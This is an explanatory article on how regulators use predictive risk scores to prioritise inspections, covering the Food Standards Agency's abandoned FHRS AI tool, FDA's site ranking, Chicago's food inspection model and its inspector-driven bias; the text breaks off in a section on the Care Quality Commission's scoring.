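# Using predictive risk scores in regulatory inspection without letting them decide: what "do not use in isolation" guidance requires and how to check it

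## What a risk score does in an inspection system

Regulators enforce rules on food hygiene, medicines, workplace safety and much else partly through inspections. An inspection regime is a regulator's rules and practices for deciding whom to visit, how often, what to check and how to respond to the findings. Many regimes now include a risk score, which is a model's estimate, expressed as a number or category, of how likely a business or site is to break the rules. Officials mostly use these scores to rank sites so that inspectors first visit those most likely to break the rules.

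Regulators that give such scores to their own staff or to other authorities often forbid them to act on the score alone. Such a rule is a sole-reliance ban, usually worded as "do not use in isolation". The UK Food Standards Agency attached one to its tool for predicting food hygiene ratings. The wording can mean several things, and an official who wants to follow it has to know how the score was produced and which decision it is used for.

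### More sites than inspectors

Most regulators have the budget to inspect only a small part of the businesses they oversee (Ribas and Bermudez, 2022, *Risk-based regulation for all*). In Norway, one authority supervises more than 220,000 enterprises, according to *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), a case study by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, medicines and medical devices, carried out more than 17,000 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, but it describes its inspectional resources as "finite" while the number of facilities grows (FDA, 2026). From 2018 to 2023, it averaged 917 foreign inspections a year, under 5% of its target of 19,200 (Flynn, 2026, *Today's Topic*).

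A regulator in this position can inspect every site at a long, fixed interval, or it can rank sites by risk. US law once required FDA to inspect domestic drug plants every two years. FDA began ranking plants by risk in fiscal year 2005, and in 2012 Congress replaced the fixed interval with a duty to inspect domestic and foreign plants on a "risk-based schedule". *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), an FDA staff manual last revised in substance in 2023, explains how the ranking works and is one of the fullest public accounts of a risk score in routine use.

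### How a score is made

Analysts usually build a risk score from past inspections. For each site that inspectors have visited, analysts record the outcome, called the label, for example as 1 for a serious violation and 0 for none. They also record the features, which are facts the regulator knew before the visit, such as the type of business, its years of trading, earlier findings and complaints. A fitting procedure finds the weights on the features that best reproduce the labels, and the analysts apply the same weights to sites where nobody yet knows the outcome.

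Logistic regression, a common way to calculate the score, adds up the weights to get a total z and converts it to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that every restaurant starts at −2.0, that being a takeaway adds 0.8 and that a recent change of owner adds 0.5. A takeaway with a new owner then has z = −0.7 and a probability of about 33%. A restaurant with neither feature has a probability of about 12%. The regulator can keep the percentage, keep only the rank order, or sort restaurants into categories. If "high" means above 30%, for instance, an official who sees only the category cannot distinguish a restaurant at 31% from one at 90%.

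About 33% of earlier takeaways with new owners had a serious violation, but nobody has inspected this kitchen.

Features can also come from outside the regulator's files. OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* describes a project in Italy's Lazio region that used TripAdvisor restaurant reviews. The team collected two million reviews, sorted a sample of 5,000 by hand for signs of poor hygiene or food poisoning, and trained an algorithm on the sample to classify new reviews. The OECD publication also describes a different use of machine learning in the province of Trento, where the agency that pays farmers for looking after their land applied it to test and revise its existing risk criteria for choosing farms to inspect.

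Some scores involve no machine learning, but a ban on relying on the score alone raises the same questions for them as for an elaborate model. FDA's manual for drug plants lists factors such as the type of site, the time since the last inspection, the record of recalls and whether the product has to be sterile. These factors rest on evidence, expert judgement or both. Ribas and Bermudez, one of whom works in inspection at Brazil's telecommunications regulator, propose a score that needs only complaint data. The score for municipality i is d_i = x_i / y_i, where x_i is the observed complaint rate and y_i is the expected rate, a weighted average of the rates in other municipalities with weights that sum to 1. They prefer the ratio to the difference because 2 complaints per million against an expected 1 is a much worse sign than 101 against an expected 100, though the gap is 1 in both cases.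 Comparing a municipality with others is also useful because, when a whole region complains, an inspector sent to one town will probably not find the cause there.

### The decisions a score can touch

A risk score can influence four kinds of decision in an inspection system. Officials can treat it as one factor among several in one kind while letting it determine the outcome in another.

Regulators most commonly use risk scores to decide whether and when to inspect a site. FDA uses a model to rank the drug manufacturing sites in its catalogue, then sends the top of the list to its inspectors. The length of the list depends on the agency's capacity, so a site with the same score can be inspected one year and not the next. The list covers only routine surveillance. FDA handles inspections before or after a drug's approval, and those made for a specific cause, through a separate process.

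A score can also determine what kind of visit a site gets. In April 2026 FDA began a pilot of one-day assessments for lower-risk facilities. FDA (2026) presents them as an addition to standard inspections, and investigators may extend a visit if they find something significant. The type of visit still matters because it affects how much is inspected. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, explain that a full inspection of a drug plant covers at least four of six systems, which include quality, production and laboratory controls, while an abbreviated one covers at least two. FDA has not said where one-day assessments fall on that scale. A score can also affect what inspectors check during a visit. Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, tried machine-generated checklists in the field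 with Norwegian labour inspectors, who traditionally use paper ones.

A score predicts what an inspector will find, so it cannot serve as evidence of what the inspector found. It can still influence the finding, because an inspector who expects trouble may search harder or write up a borderline fault that would pass elsewhere. If that finding later becomes a label, the prediction will be counted as correct even though the score helped produce the result. Richardson and Snow note that FDA's pilot does not change the evidentiary standards for judging compliance.

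The last decision is what sanction to impose. FDA makes this decision separately from its risk ranking. It removes plants whose last inspection resulted in a finding of "official action indicated" from routine planning and decides on their reinspection as part of enforcement. An example from outside inspection shows a score leading directly to a penalty. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that a European data protection authority fined an online platform for deactivating people's accounts, without human assessment, when its system detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The platform can still appeal.

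### Decision support, decisive use and "in isolation"

In decision support, a person weighs the score with other information and can set it aside. In decisive use, the score settles the outcome because other information is absent, unread or never changes the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, draws a related legal distinction between public authorities that automate a decision and those in which a system recommends and an official decides, and notes that UK law treats the two differently. An official's signature doesn't show that a score was used only as decision support, because an official can sign every recommendation without reading it.

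In most published designs, risk scores are meant to support inspectors' decisions. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* concludes that combining human and artificial intelligence will probably serve inspectorates best. Verspeek's (2026) master's thesis on the Dutch nuclear safety regulator, *The potential and risks of data-driven risk-based inspection for regulatory oversight*, proposes feeding scores into the annual plan and leaving the final choice to professional judgement. Her evidence comes from a simulation. Neither work can show how officials use such scores in their daily work.

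A decision can rest on a score "in isolation" in three senses, and all three can apply to the same restaurant. Suppose a new noodle bar has registered with its council and is waiting for its first visit. The council's model gives it a low score, and it is 180th in the queue. Officers can visit only 60 businesses in the queue this quarter.

The officer has nothing to weigh the noodle bar's score against. Nobody has inspected the business, no customer has complained, and the registration form holds only its name, address and type, which the model has already used. She can comply with the ban on using the score in isolation only by getting new information, perhaps through a phone call or short questionnaire, or by deciding on a basis that doesn't need the score. FDA does the latter for drug plants. It assigns any site without a prior routine inspection for a visit "regardless of risk score".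 A council with hundreds of new food businesses may lack the resources to do the same.

**Nothing else was consulted.** Suppose the council does hold more information: a neighbour has reported rats, and a licensing colleague noted that the kitchen has no hand-washing basin. The officer who draws up the schedule sorts the list by score and takes the top 60 without opening the file, which the procedure allows. A council can fix this with little effort by having someone read the file before the list goes out.

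**Other things were consulted but never changed the result.** This time the officer reads the complaint, writes "reviewed" and leaves the noodle bar at 180th. She may be right, since the complaint may be flimsy. But if she and her colleagues have done the same with the last 400 files, whatever those files contained, their reading has no effect and the score decides. No single file can show this. Even a long run of agreement can have an innocent cause. If the model already counts complaints among its features, the score already reflects the complaint the officer reads.

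If an office takes "in isolation" to mean only that staff must consult other information, it can comply just by opening files. European data protection law appears to require more. According to National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval probably won't be enough under that law, and the reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. For example, an officer who has only the score doesn't have enough information, and an officer who has read everything still lacks authority if they may not move a restaurant up the queue.

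### Overrides, errors and missing outcomes

An override is an official's decision to depart from the score's recommendation, such as moving the noodle bar from 180th place into this quarter's 60. FDA's inspectors can ask to have a drug plant removed from the list, and the office that runs the model then investigates the reason. The manual gives two grounds for removal: the plant was inspected recently, or the agency's information about it is out of date. Both are corrections of fact, and the manual gives no procedure for an inspector who accepts the facts but thinks the ranking is wrong.

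Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. The officer who leaves the noodle bar in 180th place despite a credible report of rats may be showing this bias. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore scores that would have helped them. The evidence on both is in "How inspectors respond to scores".

The hit rate is the share of inspections that find a violation. If 30 of 100 inspections find one, the hit rate is 30%. Regulators like the figure because it is easy to calculate, but it means little without information on how the sites were chosen and how hard the inspectors looked. FDA had completed about 46 one-day assessments by late April 2026, and most ended with no action indicated. Richardson and Snow observe that this may mean the sites were selected well or only confirm that low-risk sites are low-risk.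 They also ask whether a one-day visit misses problems that a longer one would catch.

A regulator learns outcomes only for the sites it inspects, so errors about the others stay hidden. This is called the selective labels problem. If the model wrongly rates new noodle bars as safe, officers seldom visit them and find few violations, so the next version of the model has little data to correct the rating. Visiting some sites at random would supply such data. Ribas and Bermudez report a consensus that random inspection is a poor option, which holds if the only aim is to find violations with this year's visits. In Verspeek's simulation, partly random visits broadened coverage. They might also help to gather data, but their direct effect on missed high-risk cases was limited, and smaller than that of better data.

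### Use in 2025 and 2026

Some regulators already use predictive risk scores, but adoption is uneven. The OECD describes economic regulators, which oversee markets such as energy and telecommunications, as being at an early stage in using artificial intelligence (AI). The FDA has gone further, and its public statements show that outsiders may learn little about a targeting tool.

In June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, a large language model assistant for its staff. FDA said in its announcement that it was already using Elsa to "identify high-priority inspection targets", but Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reported that this use would come soon and that the agency had not specified which inspections it meant. FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising and gave no scoring method. A language model can suggest a target without fixed scoring weights that a reviewer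 could examine, which makes its suggestion harder to check than a place in the drug-plant ranking.

The claim that FDA's one-day inspection pilot uses AI comes from Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, who told a conference on 6 May 2026 that AI was identifying the low-risk sites. Richardson and Snow quote his remarks, and BioSpace's *FDA pilots AI-informed one-day facility inspections* reports the same. FDA's press release lists the selection criteria (product type, earlier inspection outcomes, operational characteristics) but does not mention AI. FDA has not published the tool, its inputs, or the threshold below which a site counts as low-risk. It plans to use the pilot's results in its risk models, where a clean one-day visit could count as support for the rating that led to the short visit.

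A third use is at the border. Donald Prater, FDA's deputy commissioner for food, has said that AI tools now predict which seafood shipments violate US law, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026).

FDA has made one general promise about human control. When it released a new version of Elsa in May 2026, it stated that its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". FDA did not explain in the announcement how experts do this when the output is a list of sites to inspect, or how often they have added or removed a site.

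## A food hygiene tool that councils were told never to use alone

Local councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland inspect restaurants, takeaways, shops and other food businesses, and rate their hygiene from 0 to 5. The Food Standards Agency runs this Food Hygiene Rating Scheme (FHRS) with the councils. A rating of 3 or higher counts as compliant. A new business has no rating until an officer inspects it.

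The queue for first inspections grew quickly during the pandemic. Jesse Williams, then head of the rating scheme, explained why in an undated Government Transformation interview, *How AI can help local authorities prioritise food inspections*. Councils moved food teams to Covid casework, officers could not make site visits, and more new businesses registered than before. Other businesses changed what they did and might have needed a fresh inspection. The number of unrated businesses peaked at 77,000 in April 2021, according to *Local authority performance update*, a report to the agency's board (Barnhouse, 2026).

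The agency paid Cognizant, a technology company, to build FHRS AI, a model that would predict the rating of each business in the queue so that councils could first visit those most likely to fail. The main public account of the tool is the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2022), a transparency record that the agency wrote for a government trial in which public bodies described their algorithms in a standard format. The advice never to use the tool in isolation comes from this record.

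### What the model used and what officers saw

Cognizant built the model with LightGBM, a machine learning framework based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts businesses with a chain of questions, such as whether a business is a takeaway and whether it opens late. LightGBM fits one tree, then repeatedly adds another to reduce the remaining errors, and sums the trees' results. The logistic regression described earlier gives each feature one weight, but in a set of trees, late opening might raise the predicted risk for a takeaway and make no difference for a supermarket. This makes it harder to explain why a particular business got its score.

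The model used about 120 data descriptors. The agency supplied each business's name, address, type and council, along with the average rating in that council's area. The 2011 census supplied data on the area's demographics and economic circumstances. HERE, a location data company, provided data through its programming interface, and the agency acknowledged that nobody had formally vetted this source. The record also lists business size and opening hours as external data.

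*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024) describes a more detailed list of the inputs, which became public through a freedom-of-information request. The census variables covered residents' country of birth, passports and languages, as well as house prices, employment, life expectancy and disability. The inputs also appear to have included retail data on whether a food outlet was Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian.

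None of the inputs in either list describes how staff in a particular new kitchen handle food. Two new takeaways of the same type and size on the same street, with similar opening hours, would probably have received similar predictions even if one was spotless and the other filthy.

For each business, the tool predicted a rating from 0 to 5 and whether the business was compliant, and gave the probability that it was compliant. Officers could view the results in a table or on an interactive map, or download them as a file. They could see only businesses in their own area and could not access the raw data. The agency describes the table and the map as showing the predicted rating and the compliance prediction, but mentions the probability only in a separate list of what users could obtain. An officer working from the table may therefore not have seen the probability.

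The missing probability matters because few food businesses fail. Barnhouse reports that about 97% of rated businesses have had a 3 or better for the last five years. New businesses may do worse, but if their results are close to that, a model that labelled every one of them compliant would nearly always be right and still be useless for choosing which to visit. Such a tool is useful for how it ranks businesses, but the record contains no accuracy figure from the agency and no estimate of how many non-compliant businesses the model would have placed near the front of the queue.

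### The limits in the record

The clearest limit was that councils were not to use a predicted rating in place of one from a formal inspection "in any situation". An auditor could check this fairly easily, because every published rating should have a matching inspection report.

The limit on setting priorities is less clear, partly because the agency worded it differently across the record. Under the tool's scope, the agency ruled out using the predicted rating "in isolation to prioritise the inspection regime" and described the process as a collaboration between the system and a human decision maker. It said this was to avoid automated decision-making, a term with legal consequences that a later section covers. Under oversight, it reported advising councils never to use the tool in isolation "without further supporting information". Under risks, it described user guidance saying that the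 model's output must not be the only indicator used to choose businesses for inspection.

These versions require different things. An officer who reads the list and agrees with it has arguably collaborated with the system, but she has not added any supporting information. A council that visited businesses in order of predicted rating and used registration date to break ties would have used more than one indicator, even though the prediction would still have determined nearly every place in the queue.

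The agency also told councils not to use the tool in place of "the current inspection regime". If "regime" meant only the visits, this instruction repeated the rule about ratings. If it included each council's existing way of choosing whom to visit, councils had to keep using that process alongside the tool, which is a much stronger requirement. In his interview, Williams described the aim in the second way, saying the tool would sit alongside councils' own prioritisation.

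### What stood behind the words

Councils could choose whether to use the tool. A council had to accept terms and conditions before its staff got access, but the record does not include them. The agency wrote a user guide that explained the features and answered common questions about recommended use. It neither provided nor required training, so councils had to rely mostly on the guide to understand what "in isolation" meant.

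The record describes no new way for a business to challenge a prediction or its place in the queue. The agency did not change the existing appeals process for hygiene ratings, reasoning that the model would help set the order of visits and should not affect how an officer assessed a business during a visit.

The agency's own list of risks makes that reasoning less secure. It names four:

- misuse of personal information, since some food businesses operate from private homes;
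- bias in the model, for example consistently low scores for one type of business;
- bias among inspectors who have seen a predicted rating before they visit;
- automation bias, which the agency also called a "technological halo effect", together with the opposite problem of officers distrusting the tool too much.

The agency was unusually candid in naming the last two risks in a public record, but its remedies for them were weak. The record lists four mitigations, numbered like the risks. If the numbers correspond, the remedy for predictions prejudicing inspectors was to hold review sessions with business and technical experts during development, along with the impact assessments. Neither would stop an officer from seeing a predicted rating of 1 before inspecting the kitchen. The agency could have asked councils to withhold predictions from the inspecting officer, but the record contains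 no such instruction.

To prevent automation bias, the agency relied on user guidance telling officers not to lean too heavily on the tool. It also examined risk in other ways, including a privacy assessment, a stakeholder assessment and a "responsible AI" assessment, which its team repeated every 10 to 12 weeks. It kept the assessments' contents confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether any of them led to a firmer safeguard.

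A year later, the Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* (2023), a case study on responsible use of AI, mentioned that users could feed outcomes back into the model to improve it. This makes inspector bias more serious, because a rating that the prediction had influenced could then have entered the model as confirmation of that prediction.

### What the record left open

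To follow the advice, an officer would first have needed to know what counted as supporting information. The agency's account of how councils already chose which businesses to visit offers a plausible answer, though the agency did not present it as one. It said councils generally considered whether the business catered to priority groups, what food it handled and how, the operator's history, the structure of the premises, and how widely the business distributed its food.

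A council could have built a desk review on that list, checking each case against other records before sending anyone out. Some of the factors would have added information. The groups of data in the record do not include the operator's history, so an officer who knew that a new owner had run a dirty kitchen elsewhere would have had information that was missing from the model. But the model already included the type of business, so an officer who gave every takeaway higher priority because takeaways are risky would have counted the same fact twice. To tell which factors were already counted, she would have needed to know what data went into the prediction, and the outputs listed in the record do not include reasons.

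The agency also gave no rule for weighing the prediction against other information. Suppose a new kitchen that cooks for a care home has a predicted rating of 5, meaning good hygiene. The council's own factors favour an early visit, because residents could become seriously ill if the prediction is wrong. Both judgements can be sound, since one is about how likely a failure is and the other is about how much harm it would do. The officer still has to choose a date, and she could use the record to justify almost any choice.

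The agency also did not settle who would check. The record mentions "possibly multiple review points" but does not identify a reviewer or require officers to write down their reasons. The 2023 case study is more definite and describes a human check of the predicted rating before any decision, but it is hard to see what that check could involve. An officer cannot check a predicted hygiene rating without inspecting the kitchen, which is the visit she is trying to schedule, though she can confirm from her desk that the business exists, is trading and is in the right category, and can look for complaints.

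Some of these gaps were understandable in a prototype. The agency wrote that it would know more about how the tool fitted into councils' decisions once councils had tried it. Councils were also separate authorities that could decline the tool, which limited how closely the agency could supervise them.

### The 2022 pilot

The record, which the agency published on 6 July 2022, includes passages about the pilot from different months. In a passage dated February 2022, the agency wrote that no end users had the tool yet and that it planned to start the pilot in April. In another, dated June 2022, it wrote that the pilot had begun at the start of April.

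*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* reports that fifteen councils took part for six weeks and that the trial cost £100,000. It does not specify whether that figure included building the model. If the six weeks ran without a break from early April, the pilot had ended before the record appeared.

The agency planned to ask councils how much time the tool saved, whether it helped them prioritise inspections, and whether it would suit their daily work. It also wanted comments on the screen design, the guidance and the need for a Welsh version, and planned to record the number of users and the time they spent in the tool. These were reasonable things to ask about new software, but none of the measures would have shown whether officers consulted anything besides the prediction, or whether other information ever changed their choices. An officer who relied on the prediction alone,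 by sorting the downloaded file and booking visits from the top, would have recorded a large time saving.

Comparing the predictions with the ratings officers later gave would have tested the model more directly. The agency listed testing the model "against human intellect" among Cognizant's development tasks, but reported no results in the record. The 2023 case study gives no pilot results either. It mentions that stakeholders used different methods to judge the accuracy of the predictions, which suggests that they had not agreed on what a good result would look like.

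A second freedom-of-information request produced the user manual and an ethical AI framework. The article reports their release but not their contents, so it does not show whether the manual was more specific about supporting information than the record was.

### Why the agency dropped the tool

The agency seems to have expected for a time to continue the work. In UKAuthority's *Foods Standards Agency develops AI tool for councils to prioritise inspections*, a spokesperson said it was reviewing the test results before deciding what to do next. Government Transformation reported that two other companies, Kainos and Faculty, had taken over the next phase from Cognizant. Both articles are undated.

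The agency had decided against live use by 6 June 2023, when it published a case study attributing the decision to "multiple reasons and competing priorities". In the same document, the agency presents the project as an example of good practice. It describes checks that compared the model's accuracy across groups, and claims that combining predictions with officers' local knowledge helps to avoid unfair decisions. It also lists as a limitation that some stakeholders were not ready to adopt an AI tool.

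The freedom-of-information article gives more specific reasons. It reports that the agency had "ethical concerns" about using demographic data and the type of food a business prepared, because these could bias the tool against certain kinds of business, and that many councils had found their own ways to deal with the backlog.

The two accounts are compatible, since "multiple reasons" could include ethical ones. But the agency leaves out the reason most useful to another regulator. If past inspectors had given lower ratings to one kind of restaurant, fairly or not, the model could have learned to predict lower ratings for new restaurants of that kind. An officer who saw "2, non-compliant" could not have told whether the cuisine or the neighbours' country of birth had contributed. Her local knowledge might have corrected an individual case by chance, but it gave her no way to find the pattern,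 and a ban on using the score in isolation does little about faults that users cannot see.

The explanation that councils had found other solutions has some independent support. Some councils said they already prioritised by risk, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Summary of stakeholder responses* to its consultation from April to June 2023. Their comments do not show how well their methods worked, or that they used them during the pilot.

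Anyone who finds the record online today could easily think the project is still running. On 29 February 2024, almost nine months after the case study, the government republished it as the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*. The new version describes the April 2022 pilot as planned in one place and under way in another, and does not mention that the agency had dropped the tool. At least one trade body seems to have thought the project was current. BFFF's *Government publish detail on FHRS artificial intelligence tool* describes a tool "to be used" for the rating scheme. The notice is undated, but it mentions a government department that did not exist until 2023, so it probably followed the republication.

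### How councils prioritise new food businesses now

Councils now use a points system that involves no prediction of compliance. The Food Standards Agency announced it for all three nations in *FSA publishes updated Food Law Codes of Practice and Practice Guidance* (2025). The version for England is in the agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025), which councils must take into account by law. A council should inspect a new business, or carry out a desktop assessment of its potential hazard, within 28 days of the business registering or of the council learning that it is open, whichever comes first.

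The Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Practice Guidance (England)* (2025) explains the score. An officer adds up points for the type of food and how the business handles it, the method of processing, and the consumers at risk. A business with 30 to 97 points should have its first inspection within the same 28 days. One with 5 to 29 points can wait up to three months. The officer may use a method other than a physical inspection for a few kinds of business in this lower group, such as food brokers who never hold the food. The noodle bar from the previous section would fall into the faster group if it scored 30, one of the possible values, for its food and handling alone.

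The hazard score reflects how much harm poor hygiene could do in a business of this kind. Unlike the FHRS AI prediction, it does not estimate whether this particular operator will break the rules. An officer can also work it out by hand and explain each point to the owner.

The hazard score has more formal influence over the timing of a visit than the agency ever proposed to give the prediction, because the total score determines the deadline. The guidance also covers a case that the FHRS AI record did not settle. If an officer learns during the desktop assessment that a business may be breaking the rules, the council can bring the inspection forward even though the hazard score stays the same. The officer may look for such information by contacting the owner or reviewing the business's online presence. The council may also prioritise a business that cannot trade until it has been inspected,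 as happens at some markets.

According to the Food Standards Agency's *Summary of Responses* to its 2025 consultation, several councils welcomed this approach and noted that it formalised what they already did. Others expected more paperwork, and some respondents worried about how long low-risk businesses might wait. The agency responded by letting councils skip the desktop assessment if they inspected within 28 days. Many councils also wanted the online registration form to ask for more detail, since a desktop assessment depends heavily on what the owner enters there.

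The backlog has meanwhile shrunk without the prediction tool. Barnhouse puts the number of unrated businesses at 36,000, about 5,000 more than before the pandemic, although new registrations reached roughly 104,000 in 2025/26. Most of the fall in the backlog came before the new code, and he credits recent gains in inspection work partly to extra staff. The figures do not show whether officers reached the worst kitchens first, or whether FHRS AI would have helped them do so.

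## Deciding what the score may settle

The Food Standards Agency banned the use of its predictions as a replacement for hygiene ratings, but councils could read its wording on using them to set priorities in several ways. A regulator can avoid this ambiguity by working out, before it writes guidance, which decisions a score may settle and which it may only inform. No score can establish that a kitchen is clean, but a score may be good enough to decide which restaurant an inspector visits in March and which in April. The same score may be much too weak to justify leaving a restaurant unvisited for three years.

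### What a prediction leaves out

A risk score is based on how similar sites fared, and only a visit can show the condition of a particular site. This is a strong reason not to base a finding on a score. The limitation matters less when scores are used to decide the order of visits, because the officer will see each site when she gets there.

The outcomes in the data are also inspectors' judgements, so a model learns the inspectors' habits along with the facts. Tierney, Luard and McCarthy (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Help Identify Underperforming Schools?*, tested five methods for predicting the grades that Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, gives to secondary schools. They used 55 features, including exam results and pupils' backgrounds, and all five methods predicted poor grades better than chance. But Ofsted's inspectors look at exam results too. If they overlook weak teaching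 at schools whose pupils do well anyway, the model will learn to predict good grades for those schools, and will still seem accurate when analysts test it against the next set of grades.

The same study illustrates the selective labels problem. It covered 2,132 of the 3,448 state secondary schools open in 2018/19, partly because a school needed at least two full inspections to be included. Ofsted usually gave schools rated good or outstanding a short inspection, which produced no new grade unless inspectors saw signs of significant change and upgraded it to a full one. A good school in slow decline could therefore go years without a new grade to serve as a label. Tierney and colleagues suggest publishing predicted grades to inform parents between inspections. The Food Standards Agency forbade councils to use its predictions in that kind of way, and the same caution seems right for schools,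 because the parents who most need a prediction are those whose school has the oldest grade.

Inspections also change the sites inspected. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) note in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that routine food inspections teach owners how to comply. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022) write in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* that Chicago's inspectors can help an owner correct a fault during the visit instead of recording a violation. Ribas and Bermudez add that monitoring often makes businesses comply without any enforcement. If a business learns that its low score will keep inspectors away, it has less reason to comply, so the score may become less accurate as the regulator relies on it more.

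A high score doesn't necessarily show where a visit would do the most good. *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*, a study of general practices in England, refers to a suggestion that inspectors should go where the potential for improvement is greatest. For example, a café owner who has misunderstood the rules on cooling rice may gain more from a visit than a repeat offender who ignored the last five visits.

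### The case for letting the score decide

Most of these objections apply to people as well. An officer who picks sites by hand also relies on how similar places have fared, knows only about sites that someone has inspected, and may share her colleagues' blind spots. She has to weigh dozens of facts in her head, and may weigh them differently from another officer. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the best algorithm in a public competition would have found 50% more violations, weighted by severity, than Boston's usual way of choosing 364 restaurants. The figure is a projection, not a field test result, but it is large enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that officers choose better.

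Ribas and Bermudez favour targeting by data partly because it limits discretion. The public often cannot see how a regulator chooses whom to inspect, and courts often cannot review the choice, which leaves room for improper influence. A rule that lets an officer set the score aside to move a restaurant up the list after a complaint about rats may also let her move a friend's restaurant down.

Human review also takes time that could go into visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a file takes 15 minutes and an inspection takes five hours including travel. Reading 1,000 files takes 250 hours, enough for 50 inspections. If reviewers then change the priority of only a handful of businesses, the council would probably have found more violations by following the score and making the extra visits.

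A regulator can test these arguments by inspecting some sites picked using the score and some picked by officers, then comparing the results. Even clearly better results from the score would not justify using it for every decision, because the harm from a wrong score depends on what the regulator does with it. An officer who visits a site three weeks late still finds the fault, but when a visit is cancelled because of a low score, nobody learns that the score was wrong.

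### The order of visits

A score that determines only the order of visits does limited harm, as long as every site is visited within a reasonable time. Chicago's system for restaurant inspections came close to working this way. The city has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food businesses and visits most of them twice a year. Its analysts trained a logistic regression on 17,075 routine inspections to predict whether inspectors would find a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature.

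The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* describes a test of its risk score. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 businesses in their normal order and found critical violations at 258. Analysts then scored the same businesses and re-ordered the inspections on paper, putting the highest scores first and keeping the same number of visits each day. The first half of the re-ordered schedule contained 178 of the 258 failing businesses (69%), compared with 141 (55%) in the first half of the real one. Both schedules contained the same 258 failing businesses, so the only gain was in finding violations earlier.

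The re-ordered schedule reached failing businesses about 7.4 days sooner on average. Kannan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 25 days, and the schedule put some failing businesses later than their real inspection dates.

When the health department adopted the model in 2015, its Director of Food Protection considered the scores together with expert knowledge and practical constraints before scheduling inspections. The simulation had tested the scores without those adjustments. The City of Chicago (2015) announced that targeting would not compromise oversight of any food business. This was plausible because the model changed only the order of routine visits, so inspectors would still visit a restaurant with a wrongly low score.

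Researchers later found that the score depended heavily on the inspector. To protect inspectors' identities, the city had grouped them into six colour-named clusters, broadly according to how often they reported critical violations. The purple cluster reported critical violations in about 41% of inspections and the brown cluster in 2.5%. In the logistic regression, the purple cluster had a weight of 1.555, which multiplied the predicted odds of a critical violation by e^1.555, or about 4.7. A critical violation at the restaurant's previous inspection had a weight of 0.427, which multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The inspector's cluster could therefore affect the score more than the findings of the last inspection.

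Kannan and colleagues describe the feature as the inspector who last visited the restaurant, while Singh and colleagues describe it as the one making the current visit. An April 2019 presentation by the City of Chicago to its Board of Health lists "Sanitarian Assigned" among the model's data, which fits the second description better. Owners don't choose the inspector in either case. In the two-month test, all 99 businesses linked to the purple cluster were among the first 234 visited, although 56 of them had no critical violation.

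The differences in rates between clusters seem to come mainly from the inspectors, rather than from purple inspectors having dirtier restaurants. When Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that inspectors from more than one cluster had visited, the rates hardly changed, still ranging from 40% for purple to 2.5% for brown.

This affected customers because inspectors worked in different parts of the city, purple ones mainly in the north and centre and brown ones mainly in the northwest and southwest. Singh and colleagues re-ran the simulation over 16 two-month periods and compared the city's nine districts. Under the original schedule, inspectors found critical violations at about the same average time in all nine. Under the model's schedule, they found them later than the city average in five districts, and at least 10 days later in two of those. Much of the benefit to the other four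 came from moving all their inspections earlier, including those of clean restaurants. The researchers found only small differences by residents' race or income, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to link a restaurant to the people it serves.

Part of the 7.4 days may also be impossible to achieve. The simulation kept each inspector with the same restaurants but scheduled the strict inspectors' visits first, and it did not account for what the other inspectors would do in the meantime. If the department reassigned the strict inspectors' visits to more lenient inspectors, those inspectors would probably record fewer violations.

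Retraining the model without the inspector feature narrowed the gaps but did not close them, because other features varied along with the inspector. Singh and colleagues had more success when they left the model unchanged, kept each cluster's share of the daily visits as it was, and used the score only to order visits within each cluster. This nearly removed the differences between clusters and greatly reduced those between districts, but it lost some of the time gained. A regulator could do the same for each inspector by having a manager assign the lists and using the score only to order the visits on each list.

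Kannan and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model helped once it was in use. After 2015, inspectors found several kinds of critical violation more often in routine inspections, as one would expect if the model worked. But they also found more violations in inspections following complaints, where earlier detection should have reduced the number or left it unchanged. City staff thought the increases were more likely due to changes they had made after feedback from the state health department.

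Even so, a score needs less supervision for ordering inspections than for any other decision. A regulator can let the score set the order if every site has a deadline for its visit and a complaint or other new information can bring that deadline forward. The regulator still has to consider likely harm separately, as in the earlier care home example.

### Who gets no visit

If a regulator has too few inspectors to get through its list, a score that sets the order of visits also determines who gets none. In the mid-2010s, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, planned to rely more on scores to prioritise inspections. *Wisdom of patients*, a study of patient feedback as a predictor of care quality, reports that the CQC was due to lose 13% of its annual budget by 2019 and planned to target its resources where the risk was greatest.

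Its tool for hospital trusts, the bodies that run one or more public hospitals, was called Intelligent Monitoring. It combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistle-blowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The CQC added these up and expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible score:

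R = 100 × (sum of indicator scores) / (2 × number of indicators)

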